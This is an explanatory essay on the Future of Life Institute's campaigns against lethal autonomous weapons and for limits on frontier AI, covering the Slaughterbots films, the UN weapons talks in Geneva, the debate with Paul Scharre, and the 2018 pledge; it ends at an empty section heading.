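# Future of Life Institute advocacy tactics, from Slaughterbots to the Superintelligence Statement

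## The Future of Life Institute and its two campaigns

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. Most of its public work belongs to one of two campaigns. The first, which FLI took up in 2015, seeks a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. The second began in 2023 and seeks limits on the most powerful AI systems, up to a ban on building AI that would outperform all humans. FLI reused much of its method from the first campaign in the second, and some of the same famous people signed in support of both.

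### Founders, leaders and money

Five people founded FLI in March 2014: Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT; Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype; Victoria Krakovna, an AI researcher; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a scholar at Tufts University. All five sit on the board in 2026. In 2024 Tegmark was President and Aguirre was Executive Director. The Future of Life Institute's *Our people* page now lists Aguirre as President and CEO and Tegmark as Founder and Chair. The staff is small relative to the publicity FLI generates. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22 employees besides the board, including a Head of Military AI.

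FLI's money came mainly from two people. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on making AI safe, and the first round of grants paid about $7 million to 37 projects. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the Ethereum platform, made a far larger gift in cryptocurrency. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* cites two figures for its value, $665 million from Philanthropy News Digest and $660 million from Politico. FLI treats part of the gift as an endowment and funds its work from it. In 2024 it spent $17.4 million and took in about $85,000. Nearly half of the spending, $8.4 million, went to grants for other organisations, and $5.3 million went to policy research, outreach and advocacy.

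FLI presents its funding arrangement as independence. According to its *Finances* page, Buterin has no role in its decisions, and the only donor with a say is Tallinn, who has been on the board from the start. The page also states that FLI refuses money from Big Tech and from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. Because FLI needs neither members nor yearly donors, it can hold an unpopular position for a long time, but outsiders can't vote to change that position or stop funding it. The board and staff decide what FLI stands for. The signature counts FLI reports measure support for the texts people signed and are weak evidence of support for FLI itself.

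In January 2023 the Swedish magazine Expo reported that FLI had offered a $100,000 grant to a foundation set up by Nya Dagbladet, a far-right online newspaper. Tegmark replied that FLI learned of the paper's positions only while vetting the grant, some months after the offer, and immediately revoked the offer.

### Autonomous weapons, the CCW and the coalition

Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) gives the usual short definition of autonomous weapons as systems that "select and engage targets without human intervention". Campaigners call them killer robots, or slaughterbots after FLI's 2017 film, and don't count remotely piloted drones, because a person decides to fire. The distinction is less clear in practice, since a weapon can do most of the selecting and leave a person to approve the result in seconds. Al-Monitor (2026) reports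 mounting concern about AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. Fully autonomous weapons were mostly a forecast when the campaign started, but Stop Killer Robots, the campaigners' coalition, told governments in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that armies were already deploying them, for example in Ukraine.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members meet in Geneva. States add separate protocols to the treaty, each covering one kind of weapon. It has 128 member states and five protocols so far. In 2016 the members set up a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons.

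The CCW decides by consensus, which in practice means that any one state can block a decision by objecting. Outright blocking is rarely necessary. A state that dislikes a text can object to a word, wait for a softer one, and object again, and the majority keeps giving way because it wants some result before the meeting closes. This happened at the conference of November 2026. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but Russia refused the word "negotiate". By the early hours of the last morning, the states had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with its legal force left open. Løvold favours a treaty and writes with some bitterness, but *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), a notice for law students at Lausanne,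 also records that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The UN General Assembly, by contrast, decides by vote. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 to 3, with Russia voting against, but such resolutions are not binding. Russia and the United States argue that no new treaty is necessary because the existing laws of war already apply to these weapons. All the states in the Geneva talks accept that existing law applies, but they disagree over whether it is enough.

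The campaign for a treaty is older than FLI, which was founded in 2014. A group of NGOs formed the Stop Killer Robots coalition in October 2012 and launched it publicly in 2013. According to the coalition's *About Us* page, Human Rights Watch coordinated it until 2021, and it is now led by a steering committee of twelve organisations, including Amnesty International and the Dutch peace group PAX. It has more than 300 member organisations in over 75 countries.

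FLI has no seat on that committee. It has brought in people whom disarmament NGOs could not easily reach, chiefly AI researchers and the founders of technology companies, and paid for films and publicity. The separation was already plain in August 2015, when the philosopher Peter Asaro wrote an article for the coalition in Scientific American. *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* opened with the news that FLI had released a letter from some 1,500 researchers. Asaro then described the lobbying at the UN as the work of "our coalition", which he said had 54 organisations from 25 countries.

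FLI's campaign overlaps with that of the Stop Killer Robots coalition. FLI's page for its 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons directs readers to the coalition's website, and at least two groups on the coalition's *Member organisations* list, the New Zealand campaign and the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines, also signed the pledge. FLI has since become more involved in diplomacy as well. It took part in two state-led conferences in April 2024, in Freetown and Vienna, and wrote a guide to autonomous weapons for diplomats.

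### The humanitarian disarmament model

Many of the coalition's members had campaigned for weapons bans before. Human Rights Watch helped win a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1995, and it chaired the campaigns behind the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines and the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions. People in the field call this approach humanitarian disarmament, which means banning a weapon because of the harm it does to people, whatever its military use. The approach has roughly four steps.

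1. **Describe the harm.** Generals can always explain why a weapon is useful. Campaigners against landmines talked instead about farmers and children who lost legs years after a war had ended, and this moved the discussion from military staffs to foreign ministries and the public.
2. **Stigmatise the weapon.** The aim is to make owning or using it shameful, so that even a government outside the treaty pays a price for it. Asaro wanted a world in which "those who might use them are stigmatized", and the text of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) likewise makes stigmatising an arms race a high priority.
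3. **Gather experts and willing states.** Doctors, lawyers and engineers lend authority. A handful of governments agree to lead and recruit others.
4. **Write a treaty.** The willing states do not wait for the unwilling ones. Both the landmine and the cluster munition treaties came out of talks held outside the CCW, after states there had failed to agree on a ban.

The fourth step addresses the consensus rule, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties. Supporters reply that the stigma also affects countries that don't sign, which is why the second step matters so much to them.

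Autonomous weapons do not fit the model well. Journalists could photograph landmine victims, but the campaign against autonomous weapons had to describe a harm that had not yet happened. Its best precedent is therefore the ban on blinding lasers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) stresses that states prohibited those lasers before their use became widespread, and it asks for the same early action on autonomous weapons. But the laser ban is the exception that went through the CCW, which means no state objected, so it is a poor precedent for acting against the wishes of Russia and the United States.

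### From weapons to frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Superintelligence, which does not yet exist, is AI that would outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* uses nearly those words and adds that many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building it within the coming decade.

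A campaign to limit frontier AI systems faces difficulties that the weapons campaign did not. A treaty can describe a landmine, but the models that count as frontier change every few months, so a campaigner must name either a threshold that will soon look old or a future system that nobody has built. FLI named a threshold in 2023, when it asked for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and a future system in 2025, in its statement on superintelligence. Frontier systems are also harder to stigmatize, because their makers sell products that many people like and use.

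The first step of the model, describing the harm, is also harder than it was for landmine campaigners, who could show it in a photograph. In 2024 Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who had called himself "freaked out" by frontier models a year earlier, told Politico that he still needed someone to show him the specific danger a law would prevent before he could legislate, in a passage quoted in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*.

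These are the main products of the two campaigns:

- **July 2015:** an open letter from AI and robotics researchers for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.
- **August 2017:** a letter to the UN from the founders of nearly 100 AI and robotics companies in 26 countries, which Conn (2017) announced on FLI's website.
- **November 2017:** the short film *Slaughterbots*, with sequels in 2021 and 2025.
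- **2018:** the pledge, whose signers promise to take no part in making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons.
- **March 2023:** the open letter for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments.
- **October 2023:** a letter with the youth group Encode Justice on licensing AI in the United States.
- **February 2024:** a letter with The Elders, a group of former world leaders, on AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons.
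- **2024:** the first AI Safety Index, in which outside experts assess AI companies.
- **October 2025:** the Statement on Superintelligence.
- **March 2026:** *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), with trade unions, religious groups and family organisations among its backers.
- **2026:** the Pro-Human Assembly, a one-day gathering in Washington.

### Four kinds of result

Campaigns like these can achieve four rather different things, and it is easy to take one for another.

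Attention means people hear of the demand. When FLI released the 2025 statement, independent news coverage appeared the same day in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Endorsement means people or official bodies back the demand. By the middle of the November 2026 conference, 98 states supported binding rules, according to the coalition's own count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The conference ended a few days later without a mandate to write any.

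Conduct means that companies or armies act differently. In 2018, after about 4,000 employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google promised not to renew the contract and not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped the weapons promise in 2025. Law means binding rules, such as the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024.

FLI counts the AI Act among its successes, calling it a milestone "that we helped shape through years of dedicated policy work". It is unclear how much of the Act is due to FLI, and the same is true of almost every success that a campaign group reports. An event that follows a campaign is weak evidence that the campaign caused it, because other groups and other events usually contributed too, and it might have happened anyway. In the weapons campaign, for example, governments began their Geneva talks in 2014, the year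 before FLI's first letter on the subject, so FLI cannot have caused them.

FLI reports on its own success, choosing which events to include and how to interpret them. Two days after the American midterm elections of November 2026, Kleinman (2026), FLI's head of US policy, announced in *Statement* that "the pro-human movement is winning". The movement may be winning, but the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and its losses this time would have happened without a movement about AI. FLI also interprets defeats hopefully. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of frontier models, FLI wrote in its annual report that the breadth of the bill's support showed growing demand and that similar laws were only a matter of time. If FLI counts both wins and losses as progress, its reports give outsiders little evidence of whether it is succeeding.

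Better evidence sometimes exists. A clause in a law may match a proposal that only one group had submitted. An official, ideally one with no reason to flatter the campaigners, may say what changed their mind. A company may change its behaviour soon after a specific demand and give that demand as the reason. Without such evidence, it is fair to say only that FLI campaigned for something that later happened.

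The same caution applies to critics who conclude that FLI's letters and films failed, on the grounds that governments have no treaty on autonomous weapons after more than a decade of talks. Under the consensus rule, one state could block a treaty even if a campaign persuaded the other 127.

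## Short films: Slaughterbots and its sequels

In 2017, campaigners against autonomous weapons had no real victims to show the public, so FLI paid for a film with fictional ones. *Slaughterbots*, which is 7 minutes and 47 seconds long, shows tiny drones killing politicians and students. It gave journalists an image of the weapon and started a debate among experts over whether anything like it could happen. The drone war in Ukraine has since settled part of that debate.

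### Where the idea came from

The film was the idea of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI. Russell had argued for limits on autonomous weapons since 2013, in articles, talks and on a visit to the White House. In an interview for AI2050's *Community Perspective*, he recalls a 2016 meeting at West Point where a senior American defence official said he had listened carefully to the objections, and that his experts saw no risk of accidentally creating Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films. Russell had instead been warning that one person could launch millions of small weapons at once, and he concluded that articles and slides weren't getting this across. He had just watched *Uncanny Valley*, a short film about video game addiction, and wanted something similar.

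Russell wrote one page, which Space Digital, a company in Manchester, turned into a script. He told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that not much of his page survived. The opening scene, a chief executive's sales pitch, came entirely from the company. The title was one of 10 or 15 candidates. The filmmakers had been saying "drones", but the word upset American officials, who did not want their remotely piloted aircraft caught up in talks about a treaty.

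### How the film persuades

Slaughterbots opens with a mock technology launch. The chief executive of StratoEnergetics, a fictional company, shows a live audience a drone that fits in his palm. It carries facial recognition software and a small shaped charge, an explosive that directs most of its force one way. The drone flies at a mannequin and blows open its skull. He says that nuclear weapons are now obsolete and that a $25 million order buys enough drones to kill half a city, "the bad half".

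Viewers have seen real companies give presentations like this one, and to believe the scene they need only accept that someone has combined existing components. According to Russell, many of his colleagues in AI thought the presentation was real. Every drone on screen is computer-generated, including the one in the chief executive's hand.

In the rest of the film, unidentified attackers use the drones to kill members of Congress and then hundreds of students, some of them at the University of Edinburgh. War on the Rocks' *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones* describes the drones as targeting people who had shared certain political posts on social media. The salesman had presented precision as a virtue, and the attackers use it to choose victims by their opinions. This danger is harder for defenders of autonomous weapons to answer than that of a robot shooting the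 wrong person, because better targeting would not remove it.

Russell then appears as himself. In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, he tells viewers that the film shows the results of "integrating and miniaturizing technologies that we already have", that thousands of fellow researchers agree with him, and that "the window to act is closing fast". The mention of fellow researchers draws on the authority of the 2015 open letter, which gives viewers who doubt the story another reason to take the warning seriously. *FLI November, 2017 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2017) asked readers to share the video, add their names to a list of more than 20,000 opponents of the weapons, write to their representatives, and support the Stop Killer Robots coalition.

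### The screening in Geneva

The release coincided with the first meeting of the CCW's group of governmental experts, from 13 to 17 November 2017. *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins 2017) announced the launch for FLI, and Russell showed the film at a coalition side event on the first day. A week earlier, AI experts in Australia and Canada had published letters asking their prime ministers for a ban, so reporters already had a story to follow. *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2018), by the coalition's coordinator, calls the film "central in generating a slew of media coverage" over the two weeks of CCW meetings. CNN, the Guardian, Fox News and the Independent all covered it. CNN's writer thought it perhaps the most nightmarish film of 2017, but said the debate had turned sensationalistic, since campaigners who now warned of "slaughterbots" had written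 of "armed quadcopters" two years earlier.

Some diplomats were unmoved. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology), Russell recalls that the Russian ambassador angrily asked why they were discussing science fiction and said that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. That Friday, the chairman, Indian ambassador Amandeep Gill, told reporters that "the robots are not taking over the world. Humans are still in charge."

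Accounts differ on what Gill was answering. *Calls mount for action on 'killer robots' after UN talks* (Simon, 2017), AFP's same-day report, presents the remark as a reply to criticism of the slow pace. Asymmetric Dialogue's *Inside the United Nations' effort to regulate autonomous killer robots* (2018) presents it as an attempt to calm the hysteria the film had stirred up. The AFP report is closer to the event, but Gill also warned against "emotionalising or dramatising this issue" and may well have had the film in mind.

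Brazil, Iraq and Uganda endorsed a ban that week, bringing the total to 22 states. The film probably didn't prompt Brazil's and Iraq's statements, because Wareham dates them to the day of the screening and governments usually prepare such statements in advance. Uganda spoke four days later, but the timing is the only evidence that the film influenced it. The talks ended with an agreement to meet for ten more days in 2018.

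Andrew Yang endorsed the film more clearly. While running for the Democratic presidential nomination, he linked to it on Twitter and called for a global ban on killer robots, shortly before his campaign failed.

### Half a city for $25 million

The chief executive's price illustrates Russell's main argument, that accurate autonomous weapons would be a security disaster. In 2013, most campaigners worried about mistakes, such as a robot shooting a child who is holding a toy gun. Russell came to think this focus was a strategic error, because a government can always promise more accurate machines. He wanted to appeal to states' self-interest instead.

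Russell argues that the size of an attack with piloted weapons depends on how many trained people the attacker has, because each weapon needs a person to guide it. Software removes this limit. Once machines can decide to kill, he told Crowder, "you can have as much death as you want". He compares this to Google, which serves a billion customers without a billion employees because a program repeats the same step as often as necessary.

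A weapon with no crew can also be very small. Russell describes a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish that carries three grams of explosive and could kill a person at close range. He supposes that factories could make these quadcopters very cheaply and that a standard shipping container could hold a million of them. He calls the scenario speculative.

By a rough calculation, the film's figure fits these assumptions. Killing half of a city of one million people for $25 million comes to $50 a death. Russell thinks a weapon that works half the time would be good enough. At that rate, the attacker needs a million drones at $25 each, or one container. The result depends on the price of the drone. At $500 each, $25 million buys 50,000 drones and kills about 25,000 people, which would still be one of the worst attacks in history but far short of half the city.

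Russell thinks such weapons would be worse than nuclear ones in two ways. A war could grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious threshold, whereas the first use of a nuclear bomb is unmistakable. And a swarm could kill only the men of a city, or only one ethnic group, and leave the buildings standing for the attacker to use.

### The exchange in IEEE Spectrum

The film's best-known critic was Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He had led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. His article *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* appeared in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum on 22 December 2017. "As a piece of propaganda, it works great," he wrote, but he thought it failed badly as an argument for a ban.

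Scharre accepted that the technology existed. He objected to four assumptions about what people would do with it, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), an opinion piece against a ban, quotes in full:

- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- Nobody has an effective defence against them.
- Governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
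- Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

Scharre was scathing about the film's treatment of defences. He said the American government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and trap small drones, and that something as simple as chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. The film's larger drones blast holes in walls to let the small ones through, which Scharre proposed to counter by building defences in layers.

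He also doubted that a treaty would help, because terrorists could already turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, just as they drive cars into crowds, and no ban would stop them. He was unsure whether a ban would cover the drones in the film, which are fairly selective in their targeting.

This last objection is stronger than it may look. The campaigners' ban would cover only weapons that choose their own targets. A person who loads one named individual's face into a drone has arguably chosen the target, and the machine only finds it. If the person instead loads a description, such as everyone who shared a certain post, the machine does much more of the choosing. The film shows both kinds of killing, and a treaty would need careful wording to cover both.

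Russell and FLI's Anthony Aguirre, Max Tegmark and Ariel Conn replied in the same magazine in January 2018. They defended the view that autonomous weapons can become scalable weapons of mass destruction. They called Scharre's pessimism about bans inconsistent with the historical record, and wrote that hoping an unregulated arms race would make people safer was "at best, wishful thinking".

Their historical examples were the bans on chemical and biological weapons. Russell had explained the reasoning to Crowder the month before. Anyone can find recipes for chemical weapons on the web, he said, but the Chemical Weapons Convention keeps large quantities off the market, partly because chemical companies must check who their customers are. He conceded that small groups would one day be able to build autonomous weapons. But a group with a few dozen drones could simply pilot them, so autonomy matters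 only to an attacker who wants tens of thousands. This answers Scharre's point about terrorists quite well, because a treaty can prevent mass production even if it doesn't stop hobbyists. Tegmark similarly argued that the stigma created by the ban on biological weapons had led to almost no bioterror attacks, even though some states cheated.

Russell knew of no defence that would stop a large swarm. The US Navy had a laser that could bring down one fairly large drone at a time. Makers could harden drones against electromagnetic pulses. Defensive drones were possible, but a country would have to station them nearly everywhere someone might attack.

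In his rejoinder, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre wrote that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen, and that these disagreements concern politics and institutions as much as engineering. He cited recent attacks in which 13 homemade drones targeted a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats targeted a Saudi oil tanker. He predicted more such attacks, at larger scale and with more autonomy, and eventually with drones that cooperate. But he thought non-state groups were unlikely to reach a scale that would count as mass destruction.

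By this point both sides expected drone attacks to grow, and neither thought this would require a research breakthrough. They disagreed about whether states would build swarms to kill civilians and whether a treaty would make that less likely. FLI continued the discussion that July by having Scharre on its podcast, in the episode *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate*.

In April 2018, a Swiss government centre for drones and robotics tested a technical detail of the film by setting off a three-gram shaped charge against a model of a human head. It concluded that the chances of survival would be very small, so the film is right that a charge this small can kill. The test did not cover whether a palm-sized drone could find its target in a crowd, or what an army would pay for a million of them.

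Russell later moved some way towards a narrower treaty. In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston, and the group discussed banning only weapons below a certain weight and explosive payload. This would rule out swarms of small antipersonnel drones but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines and aircraft. The model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Russell considers such a deal better than nothing but far from ideal, because it would accept the principle that machines may decide whom to kill.

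### Predictions and the drone war

For some years the sceptics seemed to be right. About three years after the film, a commenter on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, noted that nobody was publicly developing such drones. This suggested to him that they were neither that easy to build nor that useful. Russell had guessed in 2017 that a wartime crash project could produce them in less than two years.

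The war in Ukraine then brought small armed drones into mass production. A Hoover Institution essay puts Ukraine's output at 10 million drones a year and predicts that it will soon double. *Drones* (2024), a technologist's post on DSHR's Blog that takes *Slaughterbots* as its starting point, estimates that the war has cut the cost of precision strikes by a factor of 10 to 100, putting them within reach of non-state groups and even individuals. Russell and FLI were right that small drones would become cheap and that governments would make them in enormous numbers.

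But the same post notes that the war had not yet produced slaughterbots. Armies buy the drones to fight other armies, and human pilots fly most of them, which does not fit Russell's view that an attacker who wants tens of thousands must make them autonomous. Ten million a year is more than 27,000 a day, and Ukraine manages this with far more pilots than a terrorist group could train. Russell's argument still holds for a single attack in which all the drones fly at once, but nobody has tried one on that scale.

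Defences against drones have a mixed record. In September 2019, Saudi Arabia's advanced air defences failed to stop 18 drones and seven cruise missiles from hitting two oil facilities, which halved the country's crude output. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* adds that the drones were probably not fully autonomous. But defenders have built much of what Scharre expected. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) describes a 2021 test in the Utah desert of DroneHunter, a drone that hunts other drones.

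In Ukraine each side keeps adapting to the other. When jamming became common, drone makers switched to models that trail an optical fibre and need no radio link. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, describes a prototype that would cut the fibres with spinning razor wire, though it is not clear that it works. In Kherson, a Russian drone chased a 52-year-old market vendor around his truck and exploded beside him. He survived with cuts and a concussion. flyingpenguin's *Kherson Killer Robots Versus the Four Human Safari Defenses* says that fishermen and municipal workers already operate most of the available defences there. Scharre was right that defences exist and can be simple, but they do not make an ordinary street safe.

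War on the Rocks found that non-state groups had used swarms only sparingly, perhaps partly because they have easier ways to kill. In *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one participant takes some comfort from the fact that trucks and rifles have been available for decades and we know roughly how often terrorists use them. The participant also grants that drones let an attacker threaten far more people with a small payload. Scharre's forecast that attacks would become more frequent and larger without causing mass destruction has held up so far.

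FLI made a broader claim. *Real-Life Technologies that Prove Autonomous Weapons are Already Here* declares that "Slaughterbots are now here" and gives as its first example the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that a UN report placed in Libya in 2020. Russell cites the report's phrase that the drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters, which leaves some doubt about how autonomously the drones operated. The Kargu-2 is the size of a dinner plate and carries enough explosive to destroy a vehicle, so FLI was using the film's word for a rather different weapon.

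### Audience figures and the sequels

The figures for the film's audience differ by a factor of more than twenty, depending on the date and on who reports them.

| Date | Views reported | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2017 | Hundreds of thousands, on YouTube | Crowder |
| 22 December 2017 | Over 2 million | Scharre, for CNAS |
| Undated | Over 3 million | War on the Rocks |
| 30 November 2021 | Over 70 million | Future of Life Institute |
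| 2023 | About 75 million, on the web | Russell, for AI2050 |

The two largest numbers come from the film's funder and its originator. They may be accurate, since other people copied the film to many sites and four years passed in between, but FLI did not say which platforms it had counted. Platforms also define a view differently, and some count a few seconds of watching. Millions of people almost certainly saw at least part of the film. The press coverage is easier to verify. Russell also noticed that stills from the film gradually began replacing pictures of the Terminator in articles about autonomous weapons, which was close to his original purpose.

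The 70 million figure appeared in *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021), the Future of Life Institute's announcement of the sequel. The sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, came out on 30 November 2021, shortly before a CCW review conference. In the film, any group that wants to attack a particular population can get the weapons. FLI acknowledged in the announcement that some people had called the first film unrealistic, and replied that armies had since used slaughterbots in battle.

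The sequel made a more specific demand than Russell's 2017 appeal, which called for a ban in general terms. For the second film, FLI adopted the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which centres on a binding prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. Jones (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, directed FLI's readers to an Amnesty International petition and promised a panel with speakers from the Red Cross and the coalition. A diplomat who disliked the film could still discuss the Red Cross proposal, which came from an organisation known for its neutrality.

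The sequel had passed two million views on YouTube by 8 December 2021, a faster start than the original's. The review conference still failed to agree on a treaty. FLI released another sequel in 2025, when news footage of real drone attacks was plentiful and a dramatisation had less to add.

### Whether fiction changes opinions

View counts measure attention, not whether a film like this moves people towards a ban. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied a version of that second question in a survey experiment, which they describe on Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public. They chose the debate over banning autonomous weapons because campaigners and the media borrow language from popular culture, such as "killer robots". In the title of the resulting 2018 paper, they answer "Yes and No" to the question of whether science fiction affects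 political fact. They studied science fiction in general, including the Hollywood stories that Russell was trying to displace, so the result is only indirect evidence about a short campaign film.

Another 2018 study, *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, is relevant to the film's tone. It reports three experiments, which found that dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violent action. The experiments found no evidence for the common belief that such stories reduce people's trust in politics or their sense that they can influence it.

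The second result is good news for FLI, because a frightening film that left viewers feeling helpless would undermine its own appeal to write to a representative. The first is less welcome, because FLI can't be sure whether a campaign that relies on dystopia encourages support for a treaty or readiness to justify violence.

### Films about frontier AI

FLI used the same method in its second campaign. *Artificial Escalation*, released in July 2023, is a short drama about AI in the systems that commanders use to control nuclear weapons. During a crisis over Taiwan, American and Chinese officers find that their new software has sped everything up and left them almost no time to work out what is happening. Nobody intends the disaster, whereas the attackers in *Slaughterbots* kill on purpose, but in both films the machines work as designed. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents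 agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was close to what the film's makers wanted, but specialists had pressed for it for years, and the film's influence on the agreement is unknown.

FLI has mostly paid other people to make films about superintelligence. In 2024 it ran a contest, Superintelligence Imagined, for creative work on the technology's risks. The grand prize went to *Writing Doom* by Suzy Shepherd, in which television writers try to make a superintelligent AI the villain of their next season and argue over whether the plot is plausible. FLI held another contest in 2025 around *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Aguirre against building AI that could replace people. It also began funding independent creators who explain AI risks on video platforms, and later bought mass advertising under the slogan Protect What's Human.

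None of these films appears to have come near the audience that FLI claims for *Slaughterbots*, and one likely reason is their subject. Viewers understand within seconds what a drone does to a mannequin, but superintelligence has no agreed appearance, and the ways it might cause harm take some explaining. *Writing Doom* makes this difficulty its plot, but it has to do so through conversation, which is harder to share than footage of an explosion.

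Russell made *Slaughterbots* to get away from the story of a machine that turns on humanity, because audiences took it for entertainment. A film about superintelligence has to tell a very similar story, so it also runs into that reaction. *Slaughterbots* was tied to a news event in Geneva and showed an unfamiliar threat. Films about AI since 2023 have had to compete with daily news about AI, and many of their viewers use chatbots and like them.

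The comparison may be a little unfair to the newer work. Paying many creators produces many modest audiences instead of one huge one, and some of those viewers will hear about AI repeatedly from a person they already follow. That might change more minds than a single viral film. FLI would have to survey viewers before and after they watched to find out, because view counts don't measure changes in opinion.

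## Pledges and company scorecards

*Slaughterbots* closed with an appeal to the public. Eight months later, FLI asked the people who might build autonomous weapons to pledge not to. About 2,400 signed, including Elon Musk and the founders of Google DeepMind. By 2026, Musk's companies had entered a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone swarms. Frontier AI companies had written their own safety promises, so FLI began grading their conduct. It has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since 2024.

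### The 2018 pledge

FLI announced the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge on 18 July 2018 in Stockholm, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which draws more than 5,000 researchers. Two of the conference's organisers, the European Association for AI and the Swedish AI Society, also signed, so the pledge had some official backing from the profession.

The signers call on governments to make laws against these weapons. Until such laws exist, they promise to "neither participate in nor support" any effort to develop, make, trade or use the weapons. FLI's letters of 2015 and 2017 asked governments to act but did not commit the signers to anything. DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), an item from a US defence information centre, noted that the people involved were promising for the first time, as individuals, not to develop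 the weapons. TechCentral.ie's *AI experts promise not to develop autonomous weapons… again* (2018) wrongly treated the 2017 letter as an earlier pledge.

Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, reported that over 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries had signed. Other reports of the launch gave 150 or more than 170 organisations, and DSIAC reported nearly 300 by late August. The Future of Life Institute's pledge page showed 5,218 signatures in 2026, about twice the number at the launch.

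Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, as did University College London, the XPRIZE Foundation and Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of unmanned vehicles. DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, also signed individually, according to WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons*. Musk already had ties to FLI as an early donor, and Meyer (2018), in *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone*, listed him as a board member.

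### How a signature might change conduct

If a signer of a public pledge later takes a weapons contract, journalists, employees and rivals can cite the signature, and the embarrassment is supposed to make the contract less attractive. Tegmark relied on this at the launch when he praised AI leaders for "shifting from talk to action" and said that autonomous weapons deserved the same disgust as bioweapons.

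Signatures can also create a norm within a profession. In early 2018, before the pledge, dozens of AI and robotics experts boycotted KAIST, a South Korean research university, over its reported work with a defence firm. The university denied that it was building killer robots and promised to do no research on autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". The boycott got this specific promise because the researchers could withhold their collaboration. Signers of the pledge promise not to work on autonomous weapons themselves, but they don't promise to stop working with colleagues or companies that do.

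FLI also hoped to influence governments. Conn wrote that the signers wanted to encourage lawmakers before the CCW meeting of August 2018. UNA-UK, a British group in the Stop Killer Robots coalition, reprinted the pledge while pressing the British government to support a ban. Twenty-six countries had backed a ban by the launch, and FLI's page later listed 30, but FLI describes their support as "independent from this pledge".

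### What the text leaves open

The pledge has no clause defining the weapons it covers. It mentions weapons "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention" in passing, in an argument about why they are dangerous. In the press release, Conn excluded drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons, since "lethal" implies killing a person. These exclusions are sensible, but the signed text does not include them.

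"Support" is just as loose. A company that trains a targeting model for an autonomous weapon clearly supports it, but it is much less clear whether a company does so by selling cloud computing or a general chatbot to an army that also has such weapons. Depending on how strictly the word is read, it would rule out anything from very little to most business with a modern defence ministry.

DeepMind signed the pledge, but FLI did not name its owner, Google, among the signers. Musk signed as an individual, so a company he controls can argue that it promised nothing. FLI also set up no reporting, no inspections and no procedure for removing signers who break the pledge.

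### Google and DeepMind

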